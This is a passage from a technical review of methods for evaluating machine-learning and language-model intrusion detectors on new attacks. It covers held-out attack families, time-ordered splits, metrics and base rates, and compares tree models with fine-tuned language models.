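Sarhan and colleagues did not hold the FPR at a fixed value, which complicates the comparison with Zaro. When they removed Fuzzers from training, the random forest's FPR was only 0.06%, compared with 0.33% to 0.38% when they removed any other class. At an FPR of 1%, it might have caught considerably more Fuzzers. Its overall accuracy in that run was 96.9%, even though it missed 85% of Fuzzers.

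To explain the differences between classes, they used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the values of one distribution must move to match another. For each feature, they compared the training data without the class to the test data that included it. Fuzzers had a high distance, as expected. But "Generic" had the highest distance with the original features, and the neural network still caught 96% of it. This is partly because removing a large class shifts the whole distribution more than removing a small one, even if both are equally unusual. The distance is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict the detection rate.

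The broadest comparison, *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023), tested 47 algorithms on 11 datasets, using 58 training sets that each lacked one attack category. XGBoost detected 38% of unknown attacks on average, and none of the four deep-learning methods exceeded 36%. An ensemble of FastABOD detectors did best, at 65%. FastABOD needs no labels and uses the angles between an event and pairs of its neighbours to measure how isolated the event is.

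XGBoost made fewer errors on the data as a whole, at 5.2 per 100 events compared with 9.2 for the FastABOD ensemble. The ensemble tended to be more accurate overall than XGBoost once unknown attacks exceeded about 10% of the test data. This suggests that the better choice depends on how common new attacks are.

That conclusion seems to contradict Zaro, whose detectors trained without attacks did worse than the supervised ones. The isolation forest, which both studies tested, caught 55% of unknown attacks in Zoppi and colleagues' study and 10.5% in Zaro's. The data differed, but the threshold probably explains much of the difference. Zoppi and colleagues chose settings that gave the best overall balance of errors and set no limit on false alarms. Their isolation forest misclassified about 12% of all events. Zaro's figure is more relevant to a team that can investigate only 1% of benign traffic.

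### The same test on a fine-tuned language model

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT with 149 million weights, to detect malicious web requests. They inserted attack strings from public collections into real browsing requests and held each of seven attack families out of training in turn. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the model caught on average over three training runs at least 94% of attacks in each of five held-out families, but only 82% of Log4Shell attacks.

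The clear failure was path traversal, an attack in which a request uses sequences such as "../" to reach files outside a website's folder. ModernBERT caught 99.8% of these requests when other path-traversal attacks were in its training data. When the family was removed, it caught between 50% and 81% over ten runs, although it caught at least 98.4% of known attacks in every run. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught an average of only 35% of path-traversal requests over the three main runs.

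No benign training request had "../" in a parameter value, so a person could have separated path-traversal attacks from normal traffic with a one-line rule. But the models in the main runs gave 76% of the plainest path-traversal requests an attack probability below 5%. Fine-tuning does not necessarily teach a model to use a feature, even one that separates attacks from normal traffic perfectly.

Three of the ten runs used the same seed, yet they caught 53%, 55% and 81% of the held-out family. Training on a graphics processor is not exactly repeatable, and tiny differences between runs were enough to change the result. Several runs are therefore needed even with a fixed seed.

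Held-out scores can also be too high when attack families share an accidental clue. The program that supplied the attack strings encoded characters such as parentheses in a way that browsers rarely do. A simple model based on short character sequences caught 88% of held-out cross-site scripting (attacks that plant a script in a web page), but only 15% after Kisielewicz and colleagues decoded the requests and retrained it. The model had mostly learned the encoding, which several families shared. ModernBERT's results hardly changed after decoding.

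An attack family held out of the labelled data may still have appeared in the model's pretraining text, and ModernBERT's could well have included public attack strings. Testing on attacks published after the model's release avoids this problem. Kisielewicz and colleagues collected exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, all newer than ModernBERT, and one set of ModernBERT runs caught 68% of them. Those runs caught 15% of the exploits that bypass a login, which often look like ordinary use of an application.

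### A recorded family is only a stand-in

In these tests, the missing family usually comes from the same laboratory network as the rest of the data, with the same machines and feature-extraction software. This isolates the effect of leaving the family out of training, but the result doesn't show how well a detector would work on another network. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* tested detectors on attacks recorded on other networks, and the detectors missed most of those attacks.

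The held-out family is also an old attack that somebody chose to record, often by running a public tool. Six such families are not a random sample of future attacks, so their average doesn't estimate the share of next year's attacks that a detector will catch. Confidence intervals across seeds don't capture this uncertainty, because they describe how much the result varies between training runs on the same attacks.

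Zaro's results could underestimate or overestimate how well detectors in real use catch new attacks. Zaro's detectors had only five attack families to learn from, while a commercial product may train on hundreds and so more often have a close relative of a new attack in its data. On the other hand, an attacker who can test an intrusion against common detectors will keep changing it until it looks normal, and the people who recorded port scans in 2017 had no reason to disguise them.

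## Testing in time order and scoring the result

In a time-ordered test, the detector trains on traffic up to a cut date and then classifies everything after it, including old attacks, new attacks and benign traffic that has changed. Which attacks count as new depends on when they occurred, whereas in a held-out family test the tester chooses them. A time-ordered test is closer to real use, but a single score combines the results for these different kinds of traffic, so the tester has to separate them.

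### Rules for the split

The standard rules come from *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of Android malware detectors that Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended to five years of apps under the same title. Applied to network traffic, they are:

1. Every training event is older than every test event.
2. In each test period, benign and malicious events come from the same dates.
3. The test data has a realistic share of attacks.

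Kan and colleagues tested Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the years, gave F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 on malware. Training on data from 2014 and testing on data from 2015 to 2018 lowered the scores to 0.47 and 0.36.

The first rule applies to everything fitted to data, not just the model's weights. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least some "data snooping", which is training with information that would not normally be available in practice, in 73% of them. One common mistake was to calculate TF-IDF weights on the whole dataset before splitting it.

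When a detector reads overlapping windows of flows, a split between two windows can put the same flows in both the training and test sets. For example, if each window holds 20 flows and a new window starts every five, neighbouring windows share 15 flows. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this by using windows that don't overlap. Running averages cause a similar problem, and *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends calculating them with a delay so that an event can't influence its own features.

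A test in time order must also account for when each label became available. If analysts identified an August intrusion only in October, a detector trained in September could not have used it as a labelled attack. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem with records of activity on individual computers. Some processes in their training data later took part in attacks, but the researchers kept them because removing them would have used knowledge from the test period.

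A language model should be older than the attacks in the test, so that its pretraining data also predates them. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 security papers on language models and found definite or likely data leakage in 47. In the paper's own experiment on finding vulnerable code, adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. The experiment didn't measure leakage through pretraining, which could have a smaller or larger effect. The review also found that 53 of the papers gave too little detail to identify the exact model, so nobody can check its pretraining dates.

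The second rule was too weak. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Drebin on benign apps from one group of app markets and malware from another. Its F1 was 0.899 when the test data followed the same split and 0.082 when they swapped the sources, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the market. Benign and malicious traffic should therefore come from the same network as well as the same dates.

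The third rule matters because some scores depend heavily on the share of attacks in the test data. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on data with 90% malware, its F1 was 0.39 on test data with 10% malware and 0.80 on test data with 90%. Both tests used the same malware, but the second had fewer benign apps that could cause false alarms.

Testers often don't know what share of a network's traffic is attacks. Recall and FPR don't depend on that share, so a tester can measure them and calculate precision for several plausible shares. Many experiments cap the largest attack classes to save computation, but this distorts the results. If the cap removes mostly old attacks, new ones make up a larger share of the test attacks and overall recall falls.

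### Set the threshold before the test period

The alarm threshold, the model's settings and the stopping point for training should be chosen using only data from before the train-test cutoff. Arp and colleagues list tuning these on the test data as a separate pitfall. It is one of the easier ones to avoid, because a separate validation set is enough to prevent it.

The threshold then stays fixed, even if the FPR changes. If Zaro had readjusted the thresholds on later traffic, the reported FPR would have been exactly 1%, hiding the increase in false alarms.

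Setting a threshold for a low target false positive rate (FPR) requires a lot of benign validation traffic. With 20,000 benign flows, 200 score above the threshold for a 1% FPR, but only two score above the threshold for a 0.01% FPR, so a couple of unusual flows determine where that threshold falls. Guerra and colleagues used the highest benign validation score as their threshold. This gives no false alarms on the validation data, but a single unusual event can raise the threshold so high that the detector misses attacks.

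They also chose when to stop training by how well each version ranked validation attacks, because the validation loss could keep falling after detection had peaked. For some datasets, taking the validation data from a later period than the training data would have left too few attacks to make that choice, so they drew both from the same earlier period. This seems reasonable as long as the final test period is not used for training or validation, though the validation scores will probably be too optimistic.

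### Area under time

Each test month should have its own score. Area under time (AUT), which *TESSERACT* introduced, summarises the series in one number between 0 and 1. For a metric $f$ measured in $N$ periods,

$$\text{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

This is the area under a line drawn through the monthly scores, divided by its length. Suppose recall over four months is 0.963, 0.937, 0.903 and 0.836. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.950, 0.920 and 0.8695, so

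$$\text{AUT}=\frac{0.950+0.920+0.8695}{3}=0.913$$

The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.913, as would a constant recall of 0.913. AUT, usually described as a measure of robustness to time, is therefore close to a plain average in which the first and last months count half. A report has to give the monthly scores as well as AUT.

Kan and colleagues tested Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network, over 48 months and found nearly the same AUT for F1, 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. Drebin's yearly scores were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and DeepDrebin's were 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37, so the neural network was ahead only in the second year. The longer test did not reproduce the advantage that the 2018 study had found for deep learning. That study covered only two years and concluded that deep learning was the most robust of its three methods, with 0.64 against 0.58 for Drebin.

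For intrusion detection, it is better to calculate AUT from recall at a fixed threshold than from F1, and to report the monthly FPR separately. F1 changes with the share of attacks, so a month with many attacks can raise it even if the detector has not improved.

### Use several cut dates

In the firewall study, BERT's score depended heavily on which of two August dates divided the data. Chow and colleagues call this kind of dependence "temporal luck" and measured it on Android malware by training on one year and testing on the next. The table gives AUT for F1. MalScan classifies apps by which of their functions call each other.

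| Training year | Test year | Drebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean (standard deviation) | | 0.72 (0.06) | 0.56 (0.16) |

Someone who tested only on 2018 would have picked MalScan, which scored at least ten points below Drebin in each of the other three years. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all cuts, and the individual results when two methods are close. But there are only four cuts, and they share some malware families, so the standard deviation describes the spread between these years and isn't a reliable margin of error for the next one.

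On a rolling schedule, a tester might train a network detector on data from January to March, set the threshold on April and test on May to July, then move every window forward by a month and repeat. Testing each detector on all three months shows how long it stays effective without an update. Using only the first test month in each round shows the performance a team would get by retraining monthly. That figure is relevant to many teams, since *Trident* (2026) describes periodic retraining on newly labelled samples as the predominant response to drift in malware detection. If labelling takes three weeks, the training data has to end at least three weeks before the test month.

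These runs form a grid, with a row for each cut and a column for each test month. Along a row, both the detector's age and the traffic change. Down a column, detectors of different ages classify the same traffic. If an older and a newer detector were both trained on a class, and their training sets are similar in size and composition, a difference in their recall on that class comes from the age of their training data. If only the newer detector had examples of the class, the difference mainly reflects how much those examples helped.

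### Separate known from new attacks in every month

To show why a score fell, the tester lists the attack classes that still have examples in the training data after all sampling, and does this for each time split. The tester then reports the share of attacks that are new each month, with separate recall for known and new attacks.

The table shows two invented networks with the same overall recall series, taken from the AUT example. Recall on new attacks is 0.30 throughout.

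| Month | Overall recall, both networks | Network A: share new | Network A: recall on known | Network B: share new | Network B: recall on known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.963 | 1% | 0.970 | 1% | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.937 | 5% | 0.970 | 1% | 0.943 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 10% | 0.970 | 1% | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 20% | 0.970 | 1% | 0.841 |

The detector has an AUT of 0.913 on both networks, but the two cases need different fixes. On network A, it detects the attack classes it was trained on as well as it ever did, and the loss comes entirely from new classes. The team needs examples of those classes or another way to detect them. On network B, almost no new classes have appeared, and the detector is getting worse at the attacks it was trained on. Fresh examples of the old classes would probably help there.

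Chow and colleagues calculated a similar share for malware, the percentage of test samples whose family was in the training data. They used it to explain why five classifiers consistently scored higher on one of two public datasets, even though both datasets followed all three rules and covered the same years. New families steadily replaced old ones in the harder dataset, but there was no such trend in the easier one.

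The list of known classes has to be rebuilt for every cut, because a class that is new in May may be in the training data by July. Repeating the breakdown with broader and narrower classes also helps.

Recall on known attacks can fall without the model ageing if the mix of attacks changes. If floods are easy to detect and web attacks are hard, a month with fewer floods lowers average recall even when recall on each family is unchanged. Reporting recall for each family shows whether this has happened. No breakdown can include attacks that nobody noticed, because they have no label and are counted as neither known nor new.

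### One test month under different metrics

A month of traffic might contain 100,000 benign flows, 9,000 known attacks and 1,000 new ones. A detector with an FPR of 1% that catches 98% of known attacks and 30% of new ones would raise 1,000 false alarms and catch 8,820 known attacks and 300 new ones.

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{99{,}000+8{,}820+300}{110{,}000}=98.3\%, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{8{,}820+300}{10{,}000}=91.2\%$$

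Both look respectable, even though the detector missed 700 of the 1,000 new attacks. The next table shows how little some metrics change with the share of new attacks missed. The middle column shows this detector, and the other two change only its recall on new attacks, to 98% and to zero.

| Metric | New attacks caught: 98% | 30% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Macro-F1, benign and attack | 0.968 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
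| Balanced accuracy, benign and attack | 98.5% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Overall recall | 98.0% | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Recall on new attacks | 98% | 30% | 0% |

Accuracy differs by less than one point between a detector that catches almost every new attack and one that catches none. The difference is somewhat larger in macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, but new attacks are still only a tenth of the attack class, so missing them has a limited effect on either score.

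Averaging over individual attack classes can change the picture completely. Suppose there are ten attack classes, and a flagged attack counts as correct whatever name the detector gives it. If nine classes are known and one is new, balanced accuracy over the ten classes and benign traffic is

$$\frac{0.99+9\times0.98+0.30}{11}=0.919$$

If instead the 9,000 known attacks fall into two large classes and the 1,000 new ones into eight small classes, and recall within each group stays the same, balanced accuracy is 0.486, even though the detector flags the same number of flows. Balanced accuracy is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the list of classes.

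Even the 30% is an average across attack families. The new attacks could be 300 flood flows, all detected, and 700 password guesses, all missed. Only reporting recall by family would distinguish this detector from one that catches 30% of each family.

The example is also generous about false alarms. Attacks are 9.1% of its traffic, so 90% of alarms are real. For an attack share $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

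$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one flow in a thousand is an attack, the same detector's precision is 8.4%, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Arp and colleagues call overlooking this effect of rare attacks the base-rate fallacy.

Flow counts also don't show how many intrusions the detector missed. The 700 missed flows could belong to 700 separate attempts or to one long intrusion in which the detector flagged other flows. Guerra and colleagues therefore used one measure that credits a detector for a correct alert on each attack, and others that measure how much of the attack it recovered. Several of their detectors did well on the first measure and poorly on the others, so their alerts would be enough to start an investigation but not much help in completing it. The time until the first alert is also worth recording, and *Temporal Analysis Framework for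 Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) lists early detection among the measures missing from most evaluations.

### Count new classes, not events

How well a detection rate predicts performance on the next new attack depends on the number of different attacks in the test, not the number of events. Events from the same tool are near-copies, and the detector usually catches most of them or almost none. If a detector catches 30% of 1,000 events from new attacks, treating the events as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33%, which is too narrow.

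Suppose the 1,000 events come from five new families of equal size, with recall of 95%, 40%, 10%, 5% and 0%. The average is still 30%, but an ordinary $t$ interval over the five families runs from zero to 79%, so the detector could be nearly useless against new attacks or could catch most of them.

Studies often compute confidence intervals by resampling events. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* gives a 95% interval of 0.0213 to 0.0216 for the random forest's macro-F1 on the single cut, although only seven attack classes were new. Its author warns that the narrow interval comes from nearly constant predictions, not from high precision. In the firewall study, Bui and colleagues resampled test events and estimated an uncertainty of about ±0.005 in the retrieval method's score. Moving the cut by six days changed that score by about 0.2, 40 times as much.

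Resampling by class gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty better. The tester averages the recall for each new class over the training seeds, then draws as many classes as there are new classes, at random with replacement, and takes the mean of their recalls. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means forms the interval. To compare two detectors, the tester should use the same classes for both in each draw, because some classes are hard for every model.

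This method is unreliable with very few classes. With only the floods and password guesses from the earlier example, a quarter of the draws contain only floods and another quarter contain only password guesses, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. With three to six classes, the interval is usually too narrow. With so few classes, a table of the individual results is more useful than any interval.

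Catching every new class doesn't settle the matter either. If a detector catches all seven new classes in a test, the 95% upper limit for the share of classes it would miss is

$$1-0.05^{1/7}=35\%$$

Even that holds only if the seven are a random sample of future attacks.

More seeds make each class's result more reliable but don't add any classes. Four models with five seeds each don't provide 20 independent observations, so Zaro used only the four model averages to test whether robust models also detected more unseen families. False alarms aren't independent either. One faulty backup program can cause thousands in a night, so when estimating the FPR, it is better to resample whole days or machines than individual benign flows.

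### A reporting template

The report should include at least one very simple method, tested under the same conditions. Guerra and colleagues compared learned detectors with a method that raised an alarm for any program name or file path that had not appeared during training. On four datasets, this method matched or beat the learned detectors they had selected, on key measures at a fixed threshold. For network traffic, a nearest-neighbour lookup or a small tree model could serve the same purpose.

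**Set-up**

- **Data:** release, dates, class counts after each cleaning step, sampling caps, attack share
- **Model:** exact version, pretraining cut-off, input fields, fine-tuning settings, number of seeds
- **Timing:** all cut dates, labelling delay, retraining schedule
- **Threshold:** target FPR, number of benign validation events, date of last adjustment
- **Definitions:** what counts as a class, a family and a known attack
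- **Baseline:** simple method and its results on every test below

**Results**

| Test | Training data | Test data | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period | Some sessions from before the cut | Other sessions from the same dates | FPR and recall by family, as an upper limit |
| Later period, known attacks | All usable data before the cut | Later months, classes with training examples | Monthly FPR; monthly recall by family; AUT for each cut |
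| Later period, new attacks | Same as above | Later months, classes without training examples | Monthly share of attacks that are new; number of new classes; recall for each; interval over classes |
| Held-out family | Data before the cut, minus one family | The missing family and benign traffic | Recall with and without the family in training, at the same target FPR; spread over seeds |
| Other network | Data from the original network only | Benign and malicious traffic from a second network | FPR at the original threshold; recall on known and new classes |

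## Choosing a model: do language models carry over better than simpler ones?

A pretrained language model might recognise a new attack because it has already processed similar text. Its pretraining data probably contained many database commands, shell commands and file paths, and the model learned which of them occur in similar contexts. If fine-tuning teaches it to flag web requests that contain `cat /etc/passwd`, which lists user accounts on Linux, it might also flag requests that contain `type C:\Windows\win.ini`, which prints a system file on Windows. A model that uses only word counts could not connect the two commands, because they have no words in common.

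Pretraining can also reduce the number of labelled examples a detector needs. Atif and Ali summarise a study by Mehavilla and colleagues (2026) in which small pretrained models came close to their best scores with 10,000 examples per class, while neural networks without pretraining needed far more. XGBoost still had the highest F1, about 0.97 compared with 0.96 for the best language model. The study included only known attacks.

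The argument is weaker for flow records, which don't look much like ordinary text. A decision tree can also compare byte counts directly, while a language model receives a number split into pieces and first has to learn what they mean together.

### XGBoost and RoBERTa on two networks

Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with a LoRA-tuned RoBERTa on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used versions of the datasets with identical NetFlow fields and sampled 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each. Both models received the same 29 fields. The datasets come from different networks and their attack labels barely overlap, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other had to handle a new network and mostly new attacks at the same time.

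| Trained on | Tested on | Metric | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | UNSW | F1 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| CIC | CIC | F1 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| UNSW | CIC | F1 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| UNSW | CIC | Recall | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| UNSW | CIC | FPR | 0.275 | 0.776 |
| UNSW | CIC | Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.548 |
| CIC | UNSW | F1 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| CIC | UNSW | Recall | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| CIC | UNSW | Balanced accuracy | 0.505 | 0.504 |

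RoBERTa and XGBoost perform equally well on the network they were trained on. When trained on UNSW and tested on CIC, they catch the same share of attacks, but RoBERTa also flags 78% of benign traffic. Its F1 of 0.658 is slightly below the 0.667 that a program would score on this balanced test by flagging every flow. At the CIC dataset's actual attack share of 11.95%, XGBoost's precision would be about 30% and RoBERTa's about 13%, hardly better than picking flows at random.

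XGBoost clearly did better, but no security team could use a detector that flags more than a quarter of benign traffic. A team could raise the alarm threshold using only benign traffic from the new network, without any examples of attacks. Atif and Ali didn't try this or report AUROC, so it is unclear how much it would have helped either model.

In the other direction, both models miss more than 96% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that a detector trained on the CIC attacks, many of them floods, learns to associate attacks with high volume. UNSW's exploits and probes generate much less traffic, so such a detector would flag few of them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Recall for each attack class would settle it, but they recorded only benign and attack totals.

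RoBERTa was trained only once on each network, and scores in this kind of test can vary widely with the random seed. When a random forest was trained on UNSW and tested on CIC, its F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 over four seeds, and RoBERTa's single result lies inside that range. XGBoost's four scores were identical because its training involved no randomness in this test, so they count as one result. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that pretraining helps with flow records on a new network, but it is too small to establish that XGBoost generally does better.

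### Removing three fields mattered more than changing the model

Before comparing the models, Atif and Ali looked for fields that might identify the recording. They fitted a one-split decision tree to each field and examined the fields whose trees had an F1 above 0.90. They then removed the suspect fields in stages, retraining XGBoost on UNSW each time.

| Fields removed | Fields left | F1 on UNSW | F1 on CIC | Attacks missed on CIC |
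|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
| Also server TCP flags and maximum TCP window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

The last step raised XGBoost's F1 on CIC by 78 points, about five times the gap between XGBoost and RoBERTa. The score on UNSW barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

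Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading information is spread across many fields. A simpler explanation is that most of it was in the three fields they removed last. Window size depends heavily on network conditions, as the earlier comparison of fast and slow connections showed. Removing only those three fields would distinguish the two explanations, but they didn't include such a run. They also suggest that packet lengths carry some evidence that holds across networks, which would explain why removing them made results slightly worse.

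The choice of fields also favoured XGBoost. Atif and Ali picked the set of 29 fields because it gave XGBoost the best F1 on the CIC data, which were also the final test data. They tested RoBERTa only with this set, not with the other two. With only TTL removed, XGBoost would have failed on CIC and RoBERTa might have come out ahead. A builder with no labelled attacks from the target network couldn't have chosen the fields this way.

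### RoBERTa's resistance to altered attacks

RoBERTa did better when Atif and Ali altered the attacks. They moved each attack flow $x$ towards the average benign flow $\mu$:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon\mu$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the flow is unchanged, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ every alterable value equals the benign average. The alteration affected 23 of the 29 fields, kept packet and byte counts as whole numbers, and left fields such as the protocol unchanged. The test used 15,000 altered attacks and 15,000 unaltered benign flows, all from UNSW.

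| $\varepsilon$ | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 |

Atif and Ali never altered the benign flows, so the FPR could not have changed. It was below 1% for both models, which they take as evidence that RoBERTa was not flagging everything. This does not show whether RoBERTa recognised the attacks despite the alterations or flagged the altered flows because they looked odd.

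Their most extreme setting, $\varepsilon = 1$, hints at the second explanation. The 23 alterable values in every altered flow were exactly the benign averages, yet RoBERTa still labelled all the flows attacks, while XGBoost labelled them all benign. Atif and Ali reasonably exclude this setting from their conclusions, since it amounts to one decision repeated 15,000 times. Still, an average of many short connections and a few huge downloads may resemble no real flow, and RoBERTa may tend to flag unfamiliar records. That tendency would also help explain why it flagged so much benign traffic from CIC.

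A noise experiment by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BERTector*, provides a partial check. They fine-tuned BERT on flow records and then added random noise to test records from NSL-KDD. They don't report the FPR, but it follows from the scores they do report. With recall $r$, precision $q$ and attack share $\pi$,

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r(1-q)}{q}$$

The accuracy figures for BERTector and XGBoost imply that about 54% of the records were attacks. Gaussian noise lowered BERTector's recall only from 99.9% to 87.3%, but raised its FPR from about 1.4% to 43%. XGBoost's recall fell from 87.8% to 49.5%, and its FPR rose from 0.7% to 18%. BERTector was still more accurate on the noisy records, at 73% compared with 64%, so part of its advantage was real. However, much of its high recall came from flagging more records overall, including benign ones.

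Even real resistance to altered attacks would say little about new ones, as Zaro's results for XGBoost showed.

### Later apps and later stages of an intrusion

Results for larger language models are more favourable. In *TrafficLLM*, Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted open models with 6 or 7 billion weights to network traffic. They wrote each packet as field names and values and trained a tokenizer on these records, which cut the average input from about 1,445 tokens to 699. They then froze the model and trained a small set of added parameters for each task.

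In one test on traffic from 53 mobile apps, TrafficLLM was trained on older traffic. Its F1 was 4.3% to 11.3% higher than the baselines' on traffic recorded a month later, and 6.7% to 18.6% higher on traffic from new app versions. This is useful evidence about gradual change, but the test didn't measure detection of new attacks or false alarms, because all the apps were known and none of the traffic was an attack.

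The other test, which is closer to the problem, used DAPT 2020, a recording of an advanced persistent threat (a long intrusion carried out in stages). Cui and colleagues trained on benign traffic and the first stage, reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for weaknesses. They tested on the three later stages, when the attacker gains a foothold, moves to other machines and steals data. TrafficLLM averaged an F1 of 89.3%, higher than three earlier methods.

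That is a good result, since stealing data through a hidden channel produces very different traffic from scanning for weaknesses. But all the stages came from one staged intrusion over a few days, and the dataset has only about 3,000 flows. Cui and colleagues hid the addresses and ports but kept other header fields, some of which might identify the attacker's machines. They show false positives only in a chart and give no false positive rate, so a security team can't estimate how many false alarms to expect.

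To test whether pretraining was responsible, they replaced the model's pretrained weights with random ones and tuned it on the same traffic, and performance fell sharply. The comparison is fair only if they trained all the weights. If they froze the random weights and trained only the added parameters, as in their normal procedure, the model would probably have done badly on any task. By contrast, when ET-BERT started with random weights and all of them were trained, it lost almost no performance on the leaky packet-by-packet split described earlier.

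Cui and colleagues also tested TrafficLLM by replaying malware and web-attack traffic recorded at a security company. Its F1 was 98.7% on malware, with at least 69% fewer false positives than earlier methods, and 99.8% on web attacks, with at least 95% fewer. The researchers don't say which of these attacks, if any, were new to the model.

### Generated domain names and shared text

Language models have done particularly well on the domain names that malware generates. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for DGA and DNS Exfiltration Detection*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) held out each of 12 families of these names in turn. They trained each detector on 6,000 names, half of them benign, and tested it on 20,000 names from the held-out family and 20,000 benign ones.

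Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, caught at least 96% of names in 11 of the 12 families. Its published precision and recall imply an FPR between 0.8% and 2.0%. In the remaining family, simda, it caught 62% of names, compared with 53% for BERT and 21% for RoBERTa.

Several families looked alike, which made the test easier. For instance, the dataset lists "pykspa" and "pykspa1" as separate classes, so removing one may have left a close relative in training. Most generators also produce random-looking names, such as `znukgz6o6fodhpv3vr.net`, so a detector that has learned to recognise these names from one generator can catch them from another. Simda's names, such as `rypydal.info`, are harder to detect because they look almost like words. Llama 3 caught only 82% of them even with simda in training.

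A simpler method can use the same patterns. Sayed and colleagues compare their results with an earlier detector based on n-grams, which are short sequences of characters. It covered nine of the 12 families. Llama 3 was more accurate on four of the nine, less accurate on four and tied on one. The n-gram detector averaged 99.0% across the nine, and Llama 3 averaged 97.0%. Most of the gap came from simda, on which the n-gram detector scored 98.6% and Llama 3 scored 80.5%. The n-gram figures appear to come from the earlier paper, so the two detectors may have had different amounts of training data. The comparison provides no evidence that detecting a new family requires a language model.

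Shared text patterns therefore explain these results well without pretraining as a factor. The evidence that pretraining helps is better for web requests. When Kisielewicz and colleagues removed an accidental encoding clue, ModernBERT held up far better than a model based on short character sequences, though it still missed many held-out path-traversal attacks.

For flow records, a tree model is the sensible starting point. It is at least as accurate as a language model on known attacks, and in Atif and Ali's test, XGBoost classified about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa. For payloads, web requests and domain names, a language model is worth testing against a character-sequence model on the same held-out families.

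### Larger models, retrieval and prompting

Whether a larger model helps seems to depend on the task. In the domain-name tests, Llama 3 did better on unseen families than the much smaller BERT. On a random split in the firewall study, however, a model over 60 times BERT's size only matched it. Cui and colleagues saw no clear gain from doubling the size of their models to 12 or 13 billion weights.

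Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage (2026), in *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks*, fine-tuned language models on 24 classes of traffic from smart devices. Llama with 1 billion weights had an F1 of 0.712, ahead of Mistral with 7 billion (0.699) and Llama with 8 billion (0.679). A random forest scored 0.716, slightly higher than all three. The smallest Llama also labelled 52 of 100 benign test flows as attacks, an error rate that is hard to see in an average over 24 classes.

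They then tested whether retrieval could help this model identify ten classes missing from fine-tuning. They stored 700 labelled flows from each class. For every test flow, the system retrieved the three most similar stored flows and added them, with their labels, to the model's prompt. The model identified the correct class 42.6% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

Sudasinghe and colleagues call this zero-shot generalisation, but the complete system had 700 labelled examples of every "unseen" class, so none of these attacks was new to it by the definition used here. The test also included no benign traffic, so it measured how well the system classified attacks but not whether it could detect them.

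Two flooding attacks account for much of the score. The system recognised 96% of HTTP floods and 94% of Slowloris attacks, but only about 29% of flows from the other eight classes. At least one of the three retrieved flows had the correct label in 63.3% of cases, so the model often picked a wrong label when a correct one was available. A baseline that copied the label of the nearest stored flow would have shown whether the language model improved on retrieval alone.

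Retrieval lets a team add a new attack class by storing examples of it, without retraining the model. But somebody must first notice the attack and label it, so retrieval can't solve the problem of detecting an attack the first time it appears.

*ZeroDay-LLM* (Alsuwaiket, 2025) reports a zero-day detection rate of 95.7% and an FPR of 2.3% for a system built on BERT with LoRA. However, "zero-day" is one of the categories the model learned to predict, and the paper mentions a limited number of zero-day training samples. It describes a 70/30 split with cross-validation, but no step that removes an attack family from training. The reported rate therefore appears to measure detection of a known class rather than of new attacks.

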